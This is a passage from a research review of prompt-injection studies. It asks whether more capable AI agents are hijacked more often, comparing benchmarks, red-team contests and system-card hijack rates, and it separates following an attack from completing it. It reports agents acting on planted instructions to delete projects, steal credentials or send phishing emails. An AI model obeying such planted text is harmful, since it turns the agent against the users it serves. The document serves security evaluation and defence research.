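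Training a model on whom to obey directly affects *w*. A model trained only to be helpful has no particular reason to refuse a request, even if it knows that a stranger made it. Yi and colleagues marked the boundaries of outside text and trained two Vicuna models to ignore any instructions inside it. Attack success fell from 12.4% to 0.5% on the smaller model and from 15.3% to 0.5% on the larger one. Without making either model larger, this training had a greater effect than most of the differences in capability among the 25 models in their benchmark.

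The Vicuna models learned to ignore every instruction in outside text, but agents often need to follow some of those instructions. Meta trained Meta SecAlign, a 70-billion-parameter model, to put the user's request above instructions in outside data. Attacks on it succeeded 1.9% of the time on AgentDojo and 9.0% of the time on AgentDyn, where it also had to follow helpful instructions from third parties. The two benchmarks differ in other ways too, but the comparison suggests that teaching a model which outside instructions to obey is harder than teaching it to obey none.

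Training may also teach a model to recognize familiar attacks without teaching it to track who is speaking. Ye and colleagues suspect that current defenses mostly work this way. If so, *d* could be high for a well-known attack and low for a new one. An increase in capability could then make a model safer on an old benchmark but leave it easy to hijack with a new attack.

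## Do weak agents resist hijacking, or just fail at the attacker's task?

A low attack success rate can mean that an agent refuses planted instructions, or that it follows them but makes mistakes. Debenedetti and colleagues suggested that such mistakes may explain AgentDojo's inverse scaling. AgentDojo's attacker goals take between one and twenty steps, and a weak agent has many chances to go wrong on the longer ones.

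Suppose that a developer replaces an older agent with a newer one. The numbers are invented.

| Agent | Follows (*f*) | Completes once it has followed (*c*) | Attack success rate (*f* × *c*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Newer | 25% | 80% | 20% |

The attack success rate quadruples even though the newer agent follows half as many injections. To keep the success rate at 5%, the newer agent could follow at most about 6% of them.

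Completion can rise this quickly because errors add up over a long task. If the attacker's goal has *k* steps and the agent gets each one right with probability *q*, then

*c* = *q*ᵏ

Raising *q* from 80% to 98% raises *c* from 11% to 82% for a ten-step goal, but only from 64% to 96% for a two-step goal. The formula assumes that steps are independent and that one mistake ruins the attack, whereas real agents sometimes correct themselves. Still, it suggests that competence matters most for long attacks.

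### Agents that start an attack and don't finish it

Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) measured both stages in *WASP* for agents that use websites. They ran private copies of Reddit and GitLab, a site for developing software, and let the attacker do only what an ordinary member could, such as write a post. They combined 21 attacker goals, such as deleting the user's project, with two easy user tasks and two forms of injection to get 84 cases.

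A program checked whether the final state of the site met the attacker's goal. A language model read the agent's reasoning and actions and judged whether the attack had diverted it from the user's task. Being diverted roughly corresponds to following the attacker's instructions. The last column of the table is the number of completed attacks divided by the number of diversions, which is an estimate of *c*.

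| Model | How the agent saw and used the site | Diverted | Attack completed | Completed, as a share of diverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Text, no memory of earlier pages | 34.5% | 2.4% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | Text, no memory of earlier pages | 32.1% | 1.2% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 v2 | Screenshots | 58.3% | 6.0% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Screenshots | 53.6% | 3.6% | 7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Tool calls | 53.6% | 0.0% | 0% |
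| o1 | Tool calls | 85.7% | 16.7% | 19% |

All of these agents began the attacker's task far more often than they finished it. Evtimov and colleagues reviewed GPT-4o's runs by hand and found that it took a first step toward the attacker's goal in nearly half of them. After that it sometimes went back to the user's task, but often clicked on something irrelevant, even when its written reasoning showed that it was still trying to do what the attacker wanted. The researchers call this "security by incompetence".

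The agents also did poorly at ordinary work on these sites, and those the team tested on a standard set of tasks, with no attack, completed only 2% to 21% of them. But skill was not the only factor in whether agents finished an attack. GPT-4o did almost as well as o1 on the ordinary tasks (19% against 21%), yet it completed only one of the 27 attacks that diverted it. Its harness kept no memory of earlier pages, which makes any long task harder.

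GPT-4o-mini and o1 used the same tool-calling harness, so they are easier to compare. GPT-4o-mini got a perfect score because it completed no attacks, even though attacks diverted it in 45 cases, more than half the total. Attacks diverted o1 in 72 cases, and it completed 14 of them, so the stronger model was worse on both *f* and *c*.

An attack success rate can also understate an improvement. When the team moved the description of o1's tools from the system message to the developer message, diversions fell from 72 to 49, but completed attacks fell only from 14 to 13.

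Even the diversion rates may underestimate how often agents follow injected instructions they read. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) points out that an agent can do one of WASP's user tasks, posting a fixed comment on an issue, without reading the description that contains the injection. An agent that skips the description hasn't shown that it can resist the injection. In that paper's stronger version of the test, the right comment depends on what the description says, so the agent has to read it.

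Later papers also define a successful attack differently. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) counts every diversion on WASP as a success, while *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) separates diversion from completion of the attacker's task. The attack success rate against o1 is 86% if every diversion counts, but 17% if the agent must complete the attacker's task.

### Agents that click and then stop

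*ANGLER* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recorded the two stages for eight newer models on nine simulated websites. Its attacking software made 100 attempts per website on each model, revising its injections based on earlier results. It planted instructions in ordinary page text, pop-ups, warning banners and advertisements, each with a button or link. An agent *engaged* if it clicked the button or link, and the attack succeeded if the attacker's goal was still in effect on the site when the run ended.

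Agents engaged with 52.4% of the pop-ups, but only 17.1% of the pop-up attacks succeeded, or roughly a third of those the agents engaged with. The agents completed 61.9% of users' tasks when there was no attack. The attackers' and users' tasks are not equally hard, but the difference suggests that limited ability explains only some of the failures after an agent engaged with a pop-up.

Huang and colleagues suggest that an agent may stop following the attack after the first click. That could explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5 clicked on 75.8% of pop-ups but only 14.0% of those attacks succeeded. The older GPT-4o clicked on 83.3%, and 42.3% succeeded. Sonnet 4.5 is probably not so much less able to finish the attacker's tasks. If it recognized the attack late and stopped, its low completion rate reflects resistance. A low *c* can therefore mean either that an agent lacked the skill to continue or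 that it refused partway through, and we can't tell which from counts of clicks and final outcomes alone.

The two most recent models rarely clicked on planted content. GPT-6.1 Sol engaged with at most 5.4% of any kind, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 with at most 2.3%. Incompetence probably doesn't explain why attacks through web pages rarely succeeded against them. When the attacker's text was added to the user's own request, attacks succeeded 32.5% of the time on GPT-6.1 Sol and 32.9% on Sonnet 5.5 (the paper's table gives 39.8% for Sonnet 5.5), so both models could complete a good share of the attacker's goals once they accepted the instruction. This method is called direct injection, and an outsider who controls only a web page can't use it.

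The average success rate across direct and web-page attacks fell only slightly, from 17.2% for Sonnet 4.5 to 15.2% for Sonnet 5.5. This average hides a large drop in average engagement with planted web content, from 69.1% to 1.9%.

### Failures that look like resistance

Some agents fail before they take even a wrong action. In InjecAgent, for example, some small models produced unusable outputs, which counted as failed attacks. Zhan and colleagues therefore also calculated attack success rates for valid outputs only. The table gives both rates for their longer prompt.

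| Model (billions of parameters) | Valid outputs | Attack success, all outputs | Attack success, valid outputs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5 | 30.5% | 6.8% | 22.4% |
| Qwen 72 | 89.8% | 20.9% | 23.2% |
| Llama 2 7 | 42.8% | 1.4% | 3.3% |
| Llama 2 70 | 45.1% | 39.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-4 | 98.8% | 23.3% | 23.6% |

The difference between the smallest and largest Qwen models almost disappears, and the smallest comes out about as easy to hijack as GPT-4. The increase remains for Llama 2 because its small and large models produced similar shares of valid outputs.

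Leaving out the invalid outputs can leave an unfair sample. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 always gave valid outputs without an attack, but did so only 1.7% of the time under attack. The injections themselves seem to have caused most of its invalid outputs, so the few valid outputs that remain are not a fair sample. The corrected rates for Qwen also varied widely, from 14.6% to 87.4% across the four sizes between the smallest and largest.

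An agent may also hold back because it lacks information. About 30% of the attacker instructions that GPT-4 drafted for InjecAgent left out a detail the tool needed. Zhan and colleagues filled in these details because an agent that stopped to ask for one would have appeared to resist the attack. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports a similar problem with Claude Haiku 4.5 on AgentDojo. No attack succeeded under the default prompt, but in the logs, the agent often put off financial actions whose details were incomplete. The researchers switched to a prompt that told the agent it had enough information to act.

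Scoring rules can also hide cases where an agent follows the attacker's instructions. AgentDojo's check treats a transfer to the wrong account as a failed attack, even though the agent tried to send the attacker money. *Heads of Security* (2026) ended any AgentDojo run that exceeded 12,288 tokens and scored both the user's task and the attacker's as failed. An agent that was still working through the attacker's instructions when it reached the limit would therefore count as having resisted the attack.

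In *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026), 26 of 80 attacks on a system of language models that controlled robots failed. The system resisted in only 6 of those 26 and did neither the user's task nor the attacker's in the other 20. Attacks that planted instructions in what the robots observed succeeded 63% of the time when the attacker's goal was simpler and 15% when it was more complex, as one would expect if long goals are harder to complete. These figures are rough because each combination of conditions had only five runs.

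### A robot arm and no refusals

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, distinguished refusal from failure in a benchmark called ArmedAgent. They had OpenAI's coding agent Codex control a simulated robot arm in 36 tasks. In some tasks, a usually harmless request is dangerous in the circumstances, such as wiping electronics with a wet cloth. In others, the user deliberately asks for something harmful, or an outsider plants an instruction in an email or software update that the agent reads.

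Human reviewers labeled each run as a successful attack, a refusal, or a failed attempt. An attack was successful if the agent brought about the unsafe outcome. In a refusal, the agent recognized the risk and either declined or waited for confirmation. In a failed attempt, the agent did not recognize the risk and tried to do the task but failed.

None of the three models ever refused, so *f* in the formula was 100% and every difference in the success rate came from *c*. Any model that looked safer had only failed at the attacker's task more often.

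The overall success rate for GPT-6 Astra rose from 72.2% at low reasoning effort to 94.3% at high effort, and Sun and Zhang conclude that a more capable agent is more likely to complete a harmful task. However, the increase came from the two groups of tasks with no outside attacker, not from injections. Judging from the published percentages, there were 11 injection cases, and Astra carried out 10 at low effort, 9 at medium and 10 at high. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra each carried out 9. The reported rates of 81.8% and 90.9% therefore differ by a single case.

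The lack of a trend may be partly because the injected goals needed little skill with the arm. One attack succeeded as soon as the agent saved a false limit on how far a joint could turn, and another only needed the robot to press Enter. Almost any competent agent can do that, so *c* had little room to rise. The team's five trials on a real arm included no injections.

### When the test software is wrong

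The errors described so far made weak agents look safer than they were. In *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, Shaw (2026) found errors that made a weak agent look more vulnerable than it was. Shaw audited the software behind an injection benchmark that had reported an attack success rate of 62.8% for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The rate was 0 out of 43 once the software was corrected and the attacks were properly delivered.

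The old software had two serious faults. It never delivered 39 of its 43 injections, but still counted those runs as attacks. It also recorded a success whenever the agent used the tool that the attacker wanted, without checking what the agent did with it. If both the user's task and the attack required a database query, an agent that ignored the attacker and did its job counted as hijacked. Shaw rescored 258 recorded attack runs and found a success rate of 21.7% when checking only which tool the agent used, but 1.2% when also checking what the agent had told the tool to do.

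Llama 3.1 could use tools, so an inability to use them doesn't explain why it was safe. It passed all ten simple tests of tool use, read the planted text in 41 of the 43 attacks, and still did the user's task 72% of the time. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, by contrast, failed all ten tests, and Shaw calls its security "unmeasurable rather than secure".

The zero still doesn't prove that Llama 3.1 recognizes attacks. These injections were subtle and required several steps, and a small model may not have understood that the text contained instructions. In that case, incompetence would have lowered *f* as well as *c*. Shaw also warns that cruder injections, or ones adapted to the model, might work. Even for these attacks, no successes in 41 readings is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%.

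In the corrected test, GPT-5.6 Terra, a much stronger model, carried out one of 43 attacks, while Llama 3.1 carried out none. With so few cases, that difference is too small to suggest that either model was easier to hijack.

### How much of the early pattern this explains

Weak models' failures at the attacker's task can't explain all of the early inverse scaling. The Inverse Scaling Prize didn't give models a long task, and Liu and colleagues still found that vulnerability correlated with model size after accounting for weak models' failures. In InjecAgent, incompetence explains most of the increase for Qwen but little of it for Llama 2.

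AgentDojo did not separately record how often models tried to follow the attacker's instructions, so we can only estimate that rate, *f*, roughly. If we assume that a model trying the attacker's task succeeds as often as it does on users' tasks when there is no attack, then *f* is its attack success rate divided by its success rate on users' tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo's attack success rate of 8% gives an *f* of 24%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 34% gives 44%.

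Using this estimate instead of the attack success rate lowers the correlation with capability from 0.73 to about 0.39. Excluding Command R+, the weakest model, lowers it further to about 0.1. The attacker's goals are not exactly as hard as the users' tasks, so the two lower correlations could easily be wrong. But they support Debenedetti and colleagues' explanation that much of AgentDojo's "inverse scaling law" could come from models getting better at completing the attacker's task, with little change in how readily they follow an injection.

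Anyone who relies on a weak agent's low attack success rate loses that protection when a stronger model goes into the same product, unless the new model also follows far fewer injections. Attacks with many steps are the most likely to become practical, because weak agents rarely finish them.

Better skills also can't raise the attack success rate above *f*, the rate at which an agent follows the attacker's instructions. In InjecAgent, GPT-4 already sent on 98% of the private data it had fetched for the attacker, so greater competence could hardly have made those thefts more frequent. For agents that can do nearly everything an attacker asks, the success rate is close to *f*, so a low success rate is much better evidence of resistance than it is for weak agents.

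## Across developers, are stronger models hijacked more often?

The early studies found the trend in small groups of models, which they tested against only a few fixed attacks. Since 2025, researchers have tested leading models from many developers against much more determined attackers, and they have not clearly found the same trend. Where they compared general capability scores with attack success, the correlation was weak and negative, and attack success often differed widely between models with nearly the same capability score.

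### Two public competitions

Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, has run two contests in which people won money for making anonymous agents misbehave. The first was the Agent Red Teaming competition in March and April 2025. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* that almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models from eight companies. The attempts took place in 44 simulated scenarios, such as a medical clerk's assistant with access to patient records. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, and each model misbehaved at least once in every scenario.

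Some of these successes were direct attacks, in which the participant played the agent's own user. Hijackings, or indirect attacks, succeeded in 27.1% of user sessions, and direct attacks in 5.7%. The gap was widest when the goal was a forbidden action, at 36.8% for indirect attacks and 4.2% for direct ones. These percentages are higher than the success rate per attempt, which was about 3.4% over the whole contest.

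The second contest, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, used only planted text. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved agents with tools for jobs such as shopping or managing email, 15 coding agents, and 8 agents that operate a computer through its screen. In one scenario, the user asks which emails are urgent, and the attacker has to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read.

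The attackers had advantages that real attackers would rarely have. They could read the conversation up to the point where their text appeared, and they knew exactly which action they needed to cause. The organizers also asked developers to turn off any extra filters around their models. However, an attempt usually counted only if the agent's reply to the user gave no sign of the attack. Dziemian and colleagues regard the results as an upper limit on how vulnerable the models are within a single turn, not an estimate of how often real attacks work.

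Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants hijacked Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 non-pilot scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Much of Gemini's high rate came from the scenarios with a computer screen, where 16.2% of attempts succeeded. Without those scenarios, Gemini would still have had the highest rate, but by a smaller margin.

Participants chose their own targets, so some models might have looked weak because skilled attackers concentrated on them. The 50 most active people accounted for about 88% of all activity. But most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and attacks did not clearly succeed more often against models with more attackers. The ranking of models also stayed largely stable as the contest went on.

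### How strong is the link with capability?

Both teams measured capability with GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. In the first contest, models with higher scores tended to be somewhat harder to attack, but Zou and colleagues give little weight to the trend because individual models fit it poorly. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini were similarly capable but differed greatly in robustness. GPT-4.5 was about ten times larger than GPT-4o and did better on capability benchmarks, but was not correspondingly more robust. The analysis also combines direct and indirect attacks, so it is only partly about hijacking.

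The Arena's results all concern planted text. The correlation between GPQA score and attack success was −0.31 (*p* = 0.3). If there were no link, a correlation at least this strong would appear about 30% of the time.

A confidence interval makes the uncertainty clearer. The usual method converts the correlation *r* to a quantity *z* whose standard error depends only on the number of models, *n*:

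*z* = ½ ln[(1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)], with standard error 1/√(*n* − 3)

For *r* = −0.31 and *n* = 13, *z* is −0.32 with a standard error of 0.32. The 95% interval for *z* is −0.94 to 0.30, which corresponds to a correlation between about −0.7 and 0.3. The Arena's data are therefore compatible with a strong tendency for more capable models to resist better, and also with a modest tendency for them to resist worse. They count against a correlation as high as AgentDojo's 0.73, at least for these models and attacks. A correlation of −0.31 would need about 40 models to reach statistical significance. The real uncertainty is probably larger than the calculated interval, because several of the 13 models come from the same developers and so are not independent.

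A science exam may also be a poor measure of what an agent can do. AgentDojo's trend was between attack success and the agents' performance on users' tasks, and *INFUSE*, from October 2026, allows a similar comparison for newer models. *INFUSE* tested 19 models on 40 long command-line jobs, such as fixing bugs and deploying software, and recorded 26,220 attacked runs without any added defense. The attackers' instructions were planted in places like files, configuration settings and terminal output. The 56 attacks had goals such as stealing login keys or installing a poisoned software package.

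*INFUSE* scores each run in two ways. GPT-4o-mini reads the run and judges whether the agent acted on the injection, even partially, which is close to measuring following. Separate software checks for concrete traces of the attacker's goal, such as a changed password file, which is closer to measuring completion. On average, GPT-4o-mini judged that the agent acted on the injection in 19.6% of runs, and the software found traces of the attacker's goal in 15.4%. The table shows some of the models, with the share of users' tasks that passed an automatic test when there was no attack.

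| Model | Users' tasks passed, no attack | Acted on injection (judge) | Left traces of attack (software) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Nano | 21.2% | 8.4% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 37.5% | 33.8% | 27.1% |
| GPT-5 | 62.5% | 26.3% | 25.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.5% | 12.6% | 19.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 30.0% | 17.6% | 15.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 57.5% | 41.9% | 36.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52.5% | 8.4% | 8.6% |
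| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.5% | 3.2% | 11.4% |

GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 passed equally many of the users' tasks, but GPT-5 acted on injections twice as often.

INFUSE reports a correlation of −0.28 between the judge's success rate and MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of academic knowledge. This figure is probably too negative, for two reasons. First, the plot behind it leaves out GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, two of the strongest models. Their rates average almost exactly the overall mean, so including them would flatten the line. Second, the plot includes Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose runs often stopped early at a cost limit. INFUSE warns against reading that model's 3.2% rate as robustness.

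For the 18 models that the team also ran without attacks, the published results let us compare attack success with performance on the users' tasks instead of the exam. The correlation between tasks passed and attack success is 0.03 by the judge's count and 0.53 by the software's. So the more capable agents did not act on injections more often, but they tended to leave more traces of the attacker's goal. We would expect this if capability raised *c*, the chance of completion, and left *f*, the chance of following, about the same.

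Both measures are too error-prone to firmly support that conclusion. The software sometimes mistakes ordinary work for an attack, so a capable agent that does more work may trigger it more often. The judge missed 24 of 60 cases in which human annotators decided that an agent had complied. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite also has a large influence on the higher correlation, which drops to 0.44 without it.

Attack success was more clearly related to the number of steps a model took. Models that used more steps on the users' tasks when there was no attack were hijacked more often when attacked, with a correlation of about 0.50. Within a single model, the correlation between run length and attack success was about zero, though it should have been positive if longer work itself made agents easier to hijack. Some other difference between the models may therefore explain the pattern, although each run, as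 in AgentDyn, had only one attacker's goal regardless of the task's length.

### Models from the same developer

Comparing models from one developer removes some of the differences that obscure these correlations. Among the three Claude models in the Arena, attack success rates fell as capability rose, from 1.3% for Haiku 4.5 to 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite likewise had a higher GPQA score and a lower attack success rate than Nova 1 Premier.

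The Claude ordering partly reflects the rule that an attack counts as successful only if the reply hides it, which Opus 4.5 most often failed to do. If only the harmful action counts, the published figures imply rates of about 3.1%, 2.7% and 2.1%, so the order is the same but the gap is smaller.

Other families do not follow this pattern. By the INFUSE judge's count, GPT-5 acted on injections three times as often as the much weaker GPT-5-Nano, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so more than twice as often as its predecessor. Among open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, the larger Llama and Gemma models had lower rates than the smaller ones, but the rate for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 rose from 20.9% at 14 billion parameters to 25.7% at 32 billion. Qwen3-4B had the lowest rate of the three Qwen models, at 10.4%, but it belonged to a newer generation, so its small size may not be the reason.

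### Attacks that carry over to other models

An attack success rate in an open contest depends on which attacks people tried on each model. To compare models on the same attacks, Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 successful attacks and reran them on all 13 contest models and two others.

| Model | Success of the selected attacks |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 53% |
| Nova 1 Premier | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% |
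| Gemini 3 Pro | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5% |

The rates are much higher than in the contest because every attack had already worked on at least one model. Gemini 3 Pro, one of the two newly added models, did far better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison favors it somewhat, since 344 of the attacks were included because they had worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro, while none had been designed for Gemini 3 Pro. This can't account for the whole difference. Even if all 344 had worked again on Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 37% of the other attacks would still have worked on it. These results don't show whether Gemini 3 Pro would hold up as well against people attacking it directly.

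Attacks that beat a robust model often worked on weaker ones too. The 44 that broke Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. But attacks that broke Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked on Sonnet 4.5 only 1% of the time. Zou and colleagues had found the same asymmetry a year earlier, and also that models from the same company tended to share weaknesses. Attacks carried over especially well between Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet and between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.

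This pattern suggests that models differ in their general ability to resist planted text, as well as in how vulnerable they are to particular tricks. That ability varies a lot among capable models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, both scored about 85% on GPQA Diamond, but attacks in the contest succeeded against them 8.5% and 4.8% of the time, respectively.

### American and Chinese models

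Government tests have found some of the largest differences between developers. In September 2025, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, announced a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents built on R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model, were on average 12 times more likely than the leading American models to follow malicious instructions. In the simulated tests, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

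The best American model also beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every capability test, so the weaker models in this comparison were easier to hijack. Among the DeepSeek models, V3.1 was the most capable, but R1-0528 was the hardest to hijack. We can't tell from a ratio of 12 how vulnerable either group was, since it could mean hijacking rates of 60% and 5%, or 6% and 0.5%.

GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, did much better in a later test, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). For each model, CAISI used a set of practice cases to pick the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks, then tried that attack on new cases. The attack picked for GLM-5.2 never hijacked it in the new cases. CAISI also used software that searches for new attacks suited to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds of this search than the other open-weight models tested, but fewer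 than the closed American ones.

GLM-5.2 was only slightly more capable than its Chinese competitors. It scored 91.4% on GPQA Diamond and 75.3% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, while DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90.4% and 73.6%. Its greater resistance to hijacking therefore probably came from something other than capability.

The comparison with American models is less even, because CAISI tested those with the safeguards their developers put around them, as customers would get them, and tested the open-weight models without any. Some of the American models' lead could come from these safeguards rather than the models. The automated search also covered only one attack goal, planted in one kind of document or message. CAISI says only that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than other open-weight models.

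### How training can hide the effect of capability

A developer decides how capable to make a model and, separately, how much to train it against prompt injection. The companies with the strongest models may also put the most effort into this training. A comparison across developers would then make greater capability appear to reduce hijacking when the training was the cause.

The following invented example shows how far this can go. Developer A trains heavily against injection and developer B hardly at all.

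| Developer | Model | Capability score | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Small | 70 | 2% |
| A | Large | 90 | 4% |
| B | Small | 40 | 20% |
| B | Large | 60 | 24% |

Each developer's larger model is easier to hijack than its smaller one. Across all four models, however, capability and attack success have a correlation of −0.73, which makes stronger models seem much safer. Training is a confounder here because it is linked to both capability and attack success and distorts the apparent relationship between them.

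The distortion can also go the other way. In the early studies, the stronger models may have been easier to hijack because they had more training in following instructions, not because they were more capable.

The Arena's results fit the idea that robustness depends more on the developer than on capability scores. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, a summary for Gray Swan, calls the model family "far more predictive" of robustness than capability is. But a family's models share much more than their training against injection, including the format in which they receive tool results and the general style of their training, and the contest can't separate these influences. Future rounds may be even harder to interpret, because the organizers gave participating developers the attacks on their own models to help them train defenses. A later model could do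 well partly because it was trained on similar attacks.

Even comparisons within one model family have confounders. A company's largest model is often its most important product and may get more safety training than a small, cheap one. A newer model may be more capable and also better trained against injection, so either could explain an improvement over the previous release.

Capability is a weak guide to how well a model handles bad information, even when there is no attacker to train against. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) gave ten recent models tasks with missing, irrelevant or wrong information, such as an inaccurate description of a tool. More capable models tended to lose less of their performance, but the trend was not statistically significant. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash were one point apart on the capability index used in the study, yet on one of the two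 benchmarks the faulty information lowered Pro's score by 4.4% and Flash's by 46.6%. The tasks contained ordinary errors rather than injections, so the study bears only indirectly on hijacking. Still, it makes it less surprising that two equally capable models can respond very differently to an attack.

### What a fair test would hold fixed

To isolate the effect of capability, a researcher would need a series of models that differ in little else. Several conditions would have to be the same for all of them:

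- **Training against injection.** Each model should get the same examples and the same amount of practice, with only its size or its general training changed.
- **The setup.** The models need the same harness, tools, safeguards and allowance for reasoning, and a budget large enough for all of them to finish. Sonnet 4.6's low rate in INFUSE shows what a tight budget can do.
- **The attacker's effort.** Attackers should have equal time to adapt to each model.
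- **Exposure.** Every model must actually read the planted text.

The test should also score following separately from completion.

The harness affects which attacks succeed, so a ranking of models from one harness can't be assumed to hold in another. INFUSE took 456 combinations of model, task and attack that had succeeded in its own simple harness and repeated them in two commercial ones, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI. Only 22% succeeded again. In Claude Code, 28% of the attacks that had worked on Claude Haiku 4.5 still worked, compared with 19% for GPT-4o-mini, even though GPT-4o-mini had been far easier to hijack in the original harness. There were only 25 Haiku cases, so that difference could be chance.

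No large comparison meets all of these conditions. The closest is a small experiment in *INFUSE* on two sizes of Meta SecAlign. Meta made both by training ordinary Llama models to resist prompt injection, so *INFUSE* could compare each one with the Llama model it started from on the same 400 combinations of task and attack.

| Size (billions of parameters) | Ordinary Llama | With SecAlign training |
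|---|---|---|
| 8 | 25.8% | 11.5% |
| 70 | 29.6% | 7.8% |

The training reduced attack success by 55% on the smaller model and by 74% on the larger one, both far too much to be due to chance. But the training did not make the models safe against skilled people. Participants in the Arena succeeded notably more often against Meta SecAlign 70B than against the Claude and GPT-5 models.

Model size had a much smaller effect. Without the training, the larger Llama was slightly easier to hijack than the smaller one, but with the training it was slightly harder. This would make sense if more capable models are more obedient to everyone until they learn whom to obey, and are then better at applying what they learned. But the margins of error overlap in both columns, and the two Llama models come from different releases (3.1 and 3.3), so the reversal is only weak evidence.

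## Within one developer's models, does the hijack rate fall from one generation to the next?

Comparing models from a single developer avoids some of the confounders in comparisons across companies. Developers publish hijack rates in system cards, the capability and safety reports released with new models. Anthropic's 2026 cards are especially useful because they report results for several generations on the same tests. The hijack rate fell sharply in the company's Sonnet and Opus lines but rose on most tests in Mythos, the line with its most capable models.

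Sonnet is the smaller and cheaper line, and Opus is the larger one. Anthropic releases the model above them in two forms, Mythos and Fable, which differ only in their safeguards. Fable is the public form, with extra protection against misuse in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published in June, this was the most capable model the company had trained. Opus 5 followed in July. Anthropic judged it much stronger than Opus 4.8 but no more capable overall than Fable 5, according to the *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.

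### What each rate counts

The cards cover three settings and an external benchmark. Rates can't be compared across these four because the attacks and tasks differ.

For the coding test, Gray Swan uses attacking software called Shade, which makes 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Gray Swan trained Shade on these scenarios against earlier models, then ran it unchanged on the newer ones. The computer-use test also uses Shade, with 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios where the agent works through a graphical interface. Anthropic built the browser test itself. Professional security testers wrote the attacks, and each of the 129 simulated environments gets 10 attempts. A program checks whether each attack succeeded. All three rates are the share of attempts that succeeded.

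The external benchmark grew out of Gray Swan's Arena contest, and CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute helped build it. It has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks that carried over well from one model to another. For this benchmark, the table shows the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, which is higher than the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

The first figure in each cell is the rate without safeguards, and the second is the rate with them. The safeguards are probes that check tool results for text that looks like an injection before the model acts on it. The browser test also uses a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. The benchmark figures are for Claude models without added safeguards. All the rates are for models that reason before they act.

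| Model, roughly in order of release | Coding | Computer use | Browser | External benchmark, 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | – | 17.8% / – | – | – |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 12.71% / 2.99% | 12.0% / 6.21% | 50.7% / 1.16% | – |
| Mythos Preview | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.43% / 0.32% | 5.9% / 0% | – |
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03% / 2.09% | 7.14% / 5.11% | 31.5% / 0.08% | 5.5% |
| Mythos 5 | 0.45% / 0.41% | 0.82% / 0.46% | 29.7% / 0% | 2.6% |
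| Sonnet 5 | 0.31% / 0.09% | 2.25% / 1.46% | 0.93% / 0% | 5.9% |
| Opus 5 | 0.56% / 0.18% | 0.54% / 0.25% | 3.70% / 0% | 2.0% |

The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of the results for Mythos Preview. The summary's computer-use rates for Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview match the ones Anthropic published in June, so the figures for all three models probably come from the same test.

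Within the Opus and Sonnet lines, the hijack rate falls in every available comparison without safeguards. The fall for Sonnet in coding is exaggerated, because Sonnet 4.6 was among the models that Gray Swan trained Shade against.

### The most capable model was not the most robust

The browser test separates the models most clearly. Attacks succeeded at least once in 81 of the 129 environments against Opus 4.8 and in only 11 against Opus 5. That drop is far too large to be due to chance. But attacks succeeded in 71 environments against Mythos 5, which Anthropic considered more capable than Opus 4.8.

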